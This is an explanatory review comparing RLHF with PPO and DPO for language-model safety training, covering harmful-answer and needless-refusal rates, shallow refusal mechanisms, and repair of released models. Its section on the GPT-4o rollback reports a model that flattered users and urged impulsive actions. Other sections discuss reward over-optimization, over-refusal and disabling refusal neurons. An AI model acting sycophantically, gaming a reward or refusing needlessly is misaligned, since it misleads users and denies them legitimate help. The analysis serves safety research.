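Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO with DPO and two other direct methods, all trained from the same supervised version of LLaMA 7B. The training data combined general instructions with 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested the models on PKU-SafeRLHF and on two sets of harmful prompts not used in training, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. It includes KTO, one of the other direct methods, and a simpler method in which PPO's reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the supervised model.

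| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO was safer than PPO on two of the three test sets and almost level on the third, where they differed by four prompts in 1,000. DPO's lead on BeaverTails is more than three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it, but each figure could still depend on chance in training.

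Differences in training data probably explain most of why this result looks like the opposite of Xu and colleagues'. Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and Xu and colleagues' DPO reached 95.8% after the same filtering. Janiak and colleagues' general instruction pairs also trained the model to stay helpful, which Xu and colleagues' filtered data did not. Both studies started from models trained on ordinary instructions without safety examples, so a mismatched starting model needn't prevent a model from learning safe behaviour through DPO if the pairs are clear enough.

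Choosing the best of 16 answers worked much less well than PPO, although both used the same reward model. On DataAdvisor, the supervised model gave harmful answers 91% of the time, so the 16 answers often included few safe ones or none. PPO, by contrast, used similar scores to change what the model wrote. The selection method worked better when the researchers made the sampling more random, because 16 more varied answers are more likely to include a safe one.

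Needless refusals were rare. On ordinary instructions, DPO refused at most 2.2% of the time and PPO at most 5.2%. These prompts didn't sound dangerous, however, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would refuse harmless questions that do, such as a parent asking which cleaners not to mix. The researchers had also adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the policy's divergence from the reference model below 6, because needless refusals rose steeply beyond that point.

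When DPO's model refused, it was more likely than PPO's to explain the danger or suggest something safe. On BeaverTails, its refusals did this at least as well as the reference answer 63% of the time, compared with 46% for PPO. Janiak and colleagues link this to DPO's longer answers and conclude that PPO better balances offering help with being concise. But their tables conflict on conciseness. At low randomness on familiar prompts, PPO's success rate is 64% in one table, while another implies 31%. DPO's is 49% in both, so it isn't clear which method was more concise.

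A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged all the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of judgements about harmful content, but the annotators had read answers from four models that were not being tested, including the judge itself. On whether a refusal was unnecessary, GPT-4o agreed with the judge about 99% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini only about half the time. The comparison of harmful answers is therefore more reliable than the comparison of refusals.

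### How much DPO's safety depends on the set-up

Janiak and colleagues also trained Qwen2, a newer model, with the direct methods but not with PPO. DPO was the safest method on LLaMA, with a harmful-answer rate of 11% on BeaverTails, but its rate on Qwen2 was 42%. KTO was less safe than DPO on LLaMA but had a rate of 17% on Qwen2, so the LLaMA results were a poor guide to choosing a method for Qwen2.

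Xiao, Chen and colleagues reported similar variation in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025). They trained two models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, always marking the safer answer as preferred, and tested them on 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The safety rate was 45.2% for Mistral 7B and 78.3% for Llama 3 8B.

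DPO's implicit reward gives no extra weight to the beginning of an answer, and they suspected that this was part of the problem. The opening words largely decide whether an answer is safe, because a model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts with "First, combine" will usually go on to comply.

Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal of 20 tokens and the rejected one is a set of dangerous instructions of 200 tokens. If training lowers the log probability of each of the last 180 tokens of the instructions by 0.1, the gap in log probability between the two answers widens by 18. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards then differ by 1.8, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. The model is still just as likely to begin the dangerous answer, but less likely to continue it in exactly the same words.

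The remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. In the example, DPO would train on only the first 20 tokens of the instructions, so it could reduce the loss only by changing how the answers begin. POET requires no new labels, additional settings or changes to the loss.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.2% | 78.3% |
| DPO with POET | 82.1% | 87.3% |

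The gap between the two models shrank from 33 points to 5. Xiao and colleagues didn't train a model with PPO, so we don't know whether POET brings DPO level with RLHF. They also didn't count needless refusals in this experiment, and a method that concentrates on opening words could plausibly teach a model to begin with a refusal too readily. The 45.2% isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' 55.4% because the prompts and judges differ.

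Shortening answers is safe only if the preferred answer in each pair is still the better one after the cut. An answer might give sound advice for ten sentences and end with a dangerous one, which the cut could remove. In general chat data scored by a reward model, 91% to 98% of pairs kept their order after the cut. In one experiment with another direct method, POET made the model worse at following instructions even though 94% of pairs kept their order. A team should check a sample of its own shortened pairs before relying on POET.

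These swings are larger than most of the gaps between RLHF and DPO, so one untuned DPO run is weak evidence of how safe DPO can be. PPO's results also depend on its set-up. Xu and colleagues showed that the basic version of PPO ruined a programming model.

Model size can also change the result. Most of these safety experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than leading commercial systems. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of introductory problems after supervised training and 29.4% after further training with PPO. Well-tuned PPO clearly improved the 34-billion-parameter model, while repeated DPO didn't improve the model at any of the three sizes tested. If model size has the same effect in safety training, tests on small models would underestimate PPO. It may not, because programming problems have an exact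 reward and safety training normally doesn't.

### How deep the changes go

Two models can refuse the same prompts through different internal mechanisms. If refusal depends on a small part of the network, someone with access to the weights may be able to disable it without damaging anything else. A safety rate wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the intact model behaves well.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, build on earlier findings that safe behaviour in many open models depends on a few thousand neurons, a small fraction of the total. They tested four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 2 to 8 billion parameters each. All four answered harmful requests much more often when the researchers interfered with those neurons.

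The four models allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Halloran lists RLHF as the alignment method for Google's Gemma 2 2B and DPO for a smaller relative of the Llama 3.2 model in this study. Gemma and Llama were about equally easy to disable, so neither method seems to guarantee deep changes. But the companies also used different data, base models and earlier stages of training. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would have to run RLHF and DPO from the same checkpoint and compare the internals of the two resulting models.

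Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also showed that DPO can spread safe behaviour across more of the model. They switched off the important neurons a few at a time while training the rest of the model with DPO on 1,000 safety pairs, along with ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When they switched the neurons back on after training, the models had learned to refuse using other parts of the network, and their refusals were much harder to disable. The models also resisted more of the disguised harmful requests that an outsider could type. For Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of ten such disguises fell from 48% to 18%, and needless refusals fell from 5% to 1% on a test of 100 prompts.

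DPO's loss is therefore compatible with either shallow or widely spread safety. Once the model has one working way of refusing, the usual loss doesn't train it to learn a second. The same should be true of PPO, because its reward model scores the finished answer and not how the network produced it. An RLHF team could try the same procedure with PPO, though training a partly disabled model against a reward model might be less stable.

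### Safety after further fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a released model on customer-service conversations, for example, may unintentionally weaken its refusals. Xu et al., Li et al., and Janiak et al. all measured safety at the end of preference training, so their rankings might not hold after further fine-tuning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude deliberate fine-tuning attacks from the threats they consider.

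The proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum concerns the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. Two networks can give the same probabilities with different weights, so they could diverge when further training changes those weights. The proof therefore doesn't settle which method gives the safer model.

Two models with nearly equal safety rates can also have very different margins. Suppose one model refuses the dangerous version of the cleaning question with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999. A test with one answer per prompt would hardly distinguish them. If later fine-tuning lowers the log odds of refusing by 5 in both, the first model refuses only 40% of the time and the second still refuses 98.5% of the time. Beta affects this margin under both RLHF and DPO, so a method might look more durable only because the researchers chose a lower beta for it.

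To test how well safety training survives further fine-tuning, a team can take an RLHF model and a DPO model with similar rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, fine-tune both on the same harmless conversations with the same learning rate and number of steps, and repeat the safety test at intervals. The team should record the probability of refusing as well as the final answer, since that probability may start to fall long before the first harmful answer appears. It should also run the supervised starting model through the same test, because some of the surviving refusals may have come from that model rather than from PPO or DPO.

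## Choosing a method, combining the two and correcting a released model

Developers have had to choose a training method before research could show which one produces the safer model. Meta used reward models for Llama 2 in 2023 and turned to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta also explored PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so DPO can also suit developers with large budgets.

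The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code, describes using both DPO and PPO in *Tulu 3* (2024). Its researchers developed their preference data with a length-adjusted version of DPO because it was simpler and faster than PPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly lower than DPO, which took 4 hours on one. The researchers kept PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a maths problem with a known solution. In this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checking program replaces the learned reward model.

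The institute has kept this order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. It applied verifiable rewards to its best DPO checkpoints for *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and trained the models in *Olmo 3* (2025) in the same sequence. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, adapts the Tülu 3 recipe to permissively licensed sources.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or say how the signals are weighted, so outsiders know that explicit rewards exist but can't examine them. That was in May 2025,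 and OpenAI may train its newer models differently.

Meta and the Allen Institute said they used DPO for its cost, speed and performance. These are good reasons, but they aren't evidence that DPO made the models safer or easier to control.

### Preference pairs without human raters

For Tülu 3, an AI model did most of the rating. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, each answered a prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The choice of judge made little difference. When the researchers tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on benchmarks and scored between 61.6 and 62.8 on safety.

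A team can read and edit an AI judge's instructions, whereas a human rater's reasons usually go unrecorded. But the instructions need to cover safety, and none of the four criteria for Tülu 3 concerns harm. A judge that applied only these criteria could rate answer B to the cleaning question highest, because it gives accurate quantities and does what the user asked.

Many of the pairs for Olmo 3 came from a simpler rule, which always marks a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. The developers first trained an early 7-billion-parameter version to imitate the larger model's answers, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used DPO to train it to favor those answers over the smaller model's, the average rose to 72.9. The contrast between the answers was evidently more useful than the preferred answers alone. On risky prompts, however,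 using this rule means assuming that the larger model's answer is also safer. A team should check a sample of those pairs, because a more capable model can write more usable instructions for causing harm.

### Labelling fresh answers with a reward model

A team can audit a reward model and still train with DPO. It first trains the reward model on human preference pairs and tests it as an RLHF team would. The current policy then generates, say, four answers to each of several thousand new prompts, and the reward model scores them. If the scores for one prompt are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.5, the first answer becomes the preferred one and the last the rejected one. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with a copy of the current policy as the reference model. The resulting model generates the answers for the next round.

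Xu and colleagues used this procedure to bring DPO's safety rate close to 100%. Like PPO, the procedure can use prompts that no rater has seen and correct faults that the policy has only just developed. But each round's preference pairs exist before training on them begins, so someone can read a sample and stop the training if the labels look wrong.

DPO ignores the size of the reward gap, so the team may want to drop pairs with very small gaps, which the reward model is most likely to have ranked wrongly.

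Changing the reference model in every round also weakens the protection that beta gives. Suppose the labels follow the reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities and each round reaches its optimum. Every round then multiplies the odds by the same factor again, and after $K$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before the first round. Five rounds with a beta of 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one round with a beta of 0.1. In the earlier example of over-optimization, the reward model gave too high a score to answer W, a string of warnings that named no products. With a beta of 0.5, W would make up 2% of the answers after one round, 20% after two and 99% after five. If the team always marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred, the policy can drift even faster, because unanimous labels give the DPO loss no stopping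 point.

So one of the main arguments for DPO, that it can't search for mistakes in a reward model, doesn't apply to this version. The team can limit the drift by keeping the original reference model throughout. It can also retrain the reward model between rounds on new human judgements of the latest answers.

### Online DPO

Online DPO shortens the cycle from a whole round to a single batch. The policy writes two answers to each prompt in the batch, a judge picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy before it writes the next answers. If the reference model stays fixed, the repeated updates don't weaken the constraint set by beta.

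The judge can be a reward model or a language model with written instructions. If testers find that the model being trained lectures people who ask about cleaning products, the team can add a sentence about lecturing to the language model's instructions and continue training without collecting new labels. The team should first run the new instructions on a fixed set of test pairs, because the new wording may also change other judgements.

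In exchange, the team gives up offline DPO's fixed dataset and much of its saving in computation. The Tülu 3 researchers took an intermediate approach. In 19,444 of the pairs they created, their own supervised model wrote one of the two answers before DPO began. Adding such pairs gave better results than using only answers from other models.

### DPO followed by reinforcement learning

When a team runs DPO before reinforcement learning, each stage has its own training signal. For Olmo 3, the DPO pairs covered chat, safety, science and other subjects. The reinforcement learning stage used programs to check mathematics, code and compliance with precise instructions, and a language model to score general chat answers from 0 to 1.

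The developers tested DPO and reinforcement learning, separately and together, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average score was 70.1 after supervised training, 72.7 after adding only DPO, 71.9 after adding only reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after adding both. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone could be due to chance.

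The tests didn't cover safety. *Olmo 3* gives overall safety scores separately for the released models at each stage:

| Model | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Unlike the Instruct models, the Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning consistently raised or lowered safety. About a tenth of the prompts for the Instruct models' DPO stage came from safety datasets, yet the 32-billion-parameter model lost three points on safety at that stage. The reinforcement learning data had no separate safety category. A team that relies on DPO for safety therefore needs to repeat its safety tests after the last stage.

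The Olmo 3 developers left the KL penalty out of the reinforcement learning stage and report that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability. That is plausible when programs check most of the answers, since the policy has no learned reward model to exploit on those tasks. But they also found that training only on precise instructions made the chat answers worse, and that mixing in other tasks prevented this. Their result doesn't justify dropping the penalty when a learned reward model supplies the whole score.

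### What each combination lets a team control

| Training | What the team can inspect beforehand | How it can change the aim | What it still has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | All the pairs | Edit the pairs | Answers that no pair covers |
| Repeated DPO with a reward model | The reward model, and each round's pairs | Change the reward model or its weights, then relabel | Drift from the original model over many rounds |
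| Online DPO with an AI judge | The judge's instructions and its choices on test pairs | Edit the instructions | Biases in the judge that the instructions don't mention |
| DPO, then verifiable rewards | The pairs and the checking programs | Edit either one | Whether the last stage weakens the effects of DPO |
| RLHF with PPO | The reward model | Change the reward model or its weights | Over-optimization and unstable training |

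Repeated DPO keeps most of the controls that people associate with RLHF, because those controls depend on an explicit score, which a team can use without PPO.

### Repairing a released model

Suppose users report that the released model praises dangerous plans for home-made cleaning products. An RLHF team can correct the reward model with new preference pairs, add a penalty for unwarranted praise, or lower the weight of any score that increases with such praise. It then repeats the reinforcement learning. A DPO team has to find the pairs that led the model to flatter, relabel or remove them, and train again. Both teams then have to repeat their safety tests.

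Changing a weight is quick, but it is harder to find the right pairs among the 271,409 that trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. In practice, a DPO team needs a rule that a computer can apply. The Olmo 3 developers used one to stop their Instruct models from writing overly long answers. In a fifth of the pairs in one set, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, so they kept only the chat pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

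The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but its maths scores fell. After reinforcement learning, the version with shorter answers performed better overall. The developers suspect that it made better use of the limited length allowed during that stage. A team that judged the edit straight after DPO might have reversed it.

Retraining may take only hours if it involves a single DPO stage. If reinforcement learning follows, the team has to repeat that too. This stage originally took about 15 days for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, and newer software cut it to six. A quicker option is to continue training the released policy on a few hundred preference pairs about the fault, using a copy of the released model as the reference model. This keeps most of the model's behaviour, but a small, uniform set of pairs may also cause likelihood displacement.

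While retraining the model, the team can use a reward model to rank several answers or block bad ones before users see them. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and the reward model flags 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it would block 9,000 of the 10,000 dangerous ones and 49,500 harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless answers could be acceptable on questions about poisons, but not on every question.

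The reward model that screens answers should not be the one used to train the policy, because the dangerous answers that remain are likely to be those that the training reward model fails to recognise. The same applies to the judge in a safety test. A DPO team can train a separate reward model for screening on the preference pairs it already has. Neither screening nor retraining has any effect on copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

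### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed account on 2 May.

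The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI said in an early assessment that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the shift toward sycophancy.

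A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.5 more total reward than a flattering one, the reference model gives both answers equally often, and beta is 0.1. Three separate changes each reduce the honest answer's lead by 0.2.

| Changes made | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | 0.3 | 5% |
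| Two | 0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

A team that tested each change alone would see 5% flattering answers every time and might accept all three.

OpenAI had tested the combined model but missed the problem. Results on its standard sets of questions looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. But such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other measures. Because the new reward signal used the same kind of evidence, the trial was unlikely to expose answers that won votes through flattery.

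Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It recognised the problem after two days of monitoring early use and feedback. Late on Sunday, it reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Returning to the previous version took about 24 hours.

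The episode gives some support for using explicit rewards. Because OpenAI's training objective had separate parts, its staff could name the signal they suspected and could in principle lower its weight or remove it. But neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the votes contributed. The separate signals also didn't help OpenAI catch the problem before release. Neither post indicates that anyone tested the new signal for a preference for flattery, which a matched-pair audit could have measured.

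DPO wouldn't have prevented the failure. If a DPO team had added pairs based on users' votes, its data would have included the same preference for agreeable answers, with the number of pairs determining that preference's weight. The new system prompt and the return to the old model, which limited the damage, would also have worked for a model trained with DPO.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release. Replacing a popular model can also lead to complaints. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. In the same announcement, it said GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

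### Fine-tuning through a provider

A team that doesn't want to run its own training can pay a provider to do it, but the options are narrowing. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* advised customers on choosing between supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. The company has since begun closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can start new training runs only until 6 January 2027.

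In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, customers write graders instead of training a reward model on preference pairs, as in RLHF. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the answer gives the correct label, and half on another model's rating of the explanation against written criteria. An auditor can read the criteria and see how much each part counts, which makes the objective unusually easy to inspect. But OpenAI recommends the method for tasks on which experts agree, and people often disagree about how cautious an answer should be. The only model that supports it is o4-mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 23 October 2026. Unless OpenAI adds another model, reinforcement fine-tuning will end before OpenAI's DPO service does.

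OpenAI's customers upload pairs of answers for DPO and can set beta between 0 and 2. OpenAI's guide to direct preference optimization recommends supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, it blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. This check is sensible because it examines the model's behaviour and not just the data. However, the categories don't include flattery or needless refusals, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI also screens the training data automatically before a run starts.

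Other providers offer similar services. Microsoft listed DPO for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on Azure in mid-2025, and in April 2026 it made training o4-mini with graders available in more regions (Microsoft, 2026). Fireworks AI's *Preference Optimization with DPO or ORPO* describes a managed service for DPO and for ORPO, a direct method that needs no reference model. A team that stops using a provider and trains an open model itself gains access to the weights and the reference checkpoint, but must provide every safety check itself.

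### Which method suits which team

**A small team with a fixed dataset** should normally start with DPO. It can afford several runs, and everyone can read the data. Before training, it should remove pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe and look for pairs whose answers are nearly the same. It should also tune the number of pairs, because some scores in the Olmo 3 experiments stopped improving or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. If the team can pay for more data, it should buy new prompts. When the Tülu 3 researchers increased a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts, average performance hardly changed.

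During training, the team should generate answers to risky prompts and count both unsafe answers and needless refusals. If DPO on clean data still gives poor results, the dataset's answers may be too unlike the model's own. The team could next try a round of fresh answers from the model, labelled by a reward model trained on the existing pairs. PPO is worth the extra work only if that also fails and someone on the team knows how to tune it.

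**A firm that learns from live user feedback** has a stronger reason to use an explicit reward. It should score users' votes separately from accuracy and safety, limit how much each account can contribute, and check whether the vote score rewards flattery before using it. It can then train models with several weights on the votes, including zero, to see how the weight affects flattery. Either PPO or repeated DPO can optimize the combined score, so the firm can choose whichever its engineers run more reliably.

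The firm also needs evidence other than votes. For instance, experts could check a sample of answers for accuracy, or the firm could ask users a month later whether the advice helped. It should test the final combination of changes as well as each one separately, and let testers delay a release if they think something is wrong. It should also keep the previous version ready for use, since returning to it is usually the quickest fix.

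**A developer that must show auditors its training objective** should choose a method based on what the auditors need to examine. A DPO developer can hand over the pairs, the value of beta and the reference model, which fully define the objective, but hundreds of thousands of pairs are hard to interpret. An RLHF developer can hand over a reward model that auditors can test with their own examples, along with the weights given to its scores and to the KL penalty. The auditors would still struggle to trace how PPO turned those scores into the final policy.

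Repeated DPO with a reward model suits this developer best. Auditors can query the reward model, read the pairs it labelled in each round, and compare the models saved before and after that round. Where the safety policy is specific enough, the developer can replace part of the learned score with written rules, which auditors can check directly against the policy. Auditors should also test the released model on prompts the developer hasn't seen.
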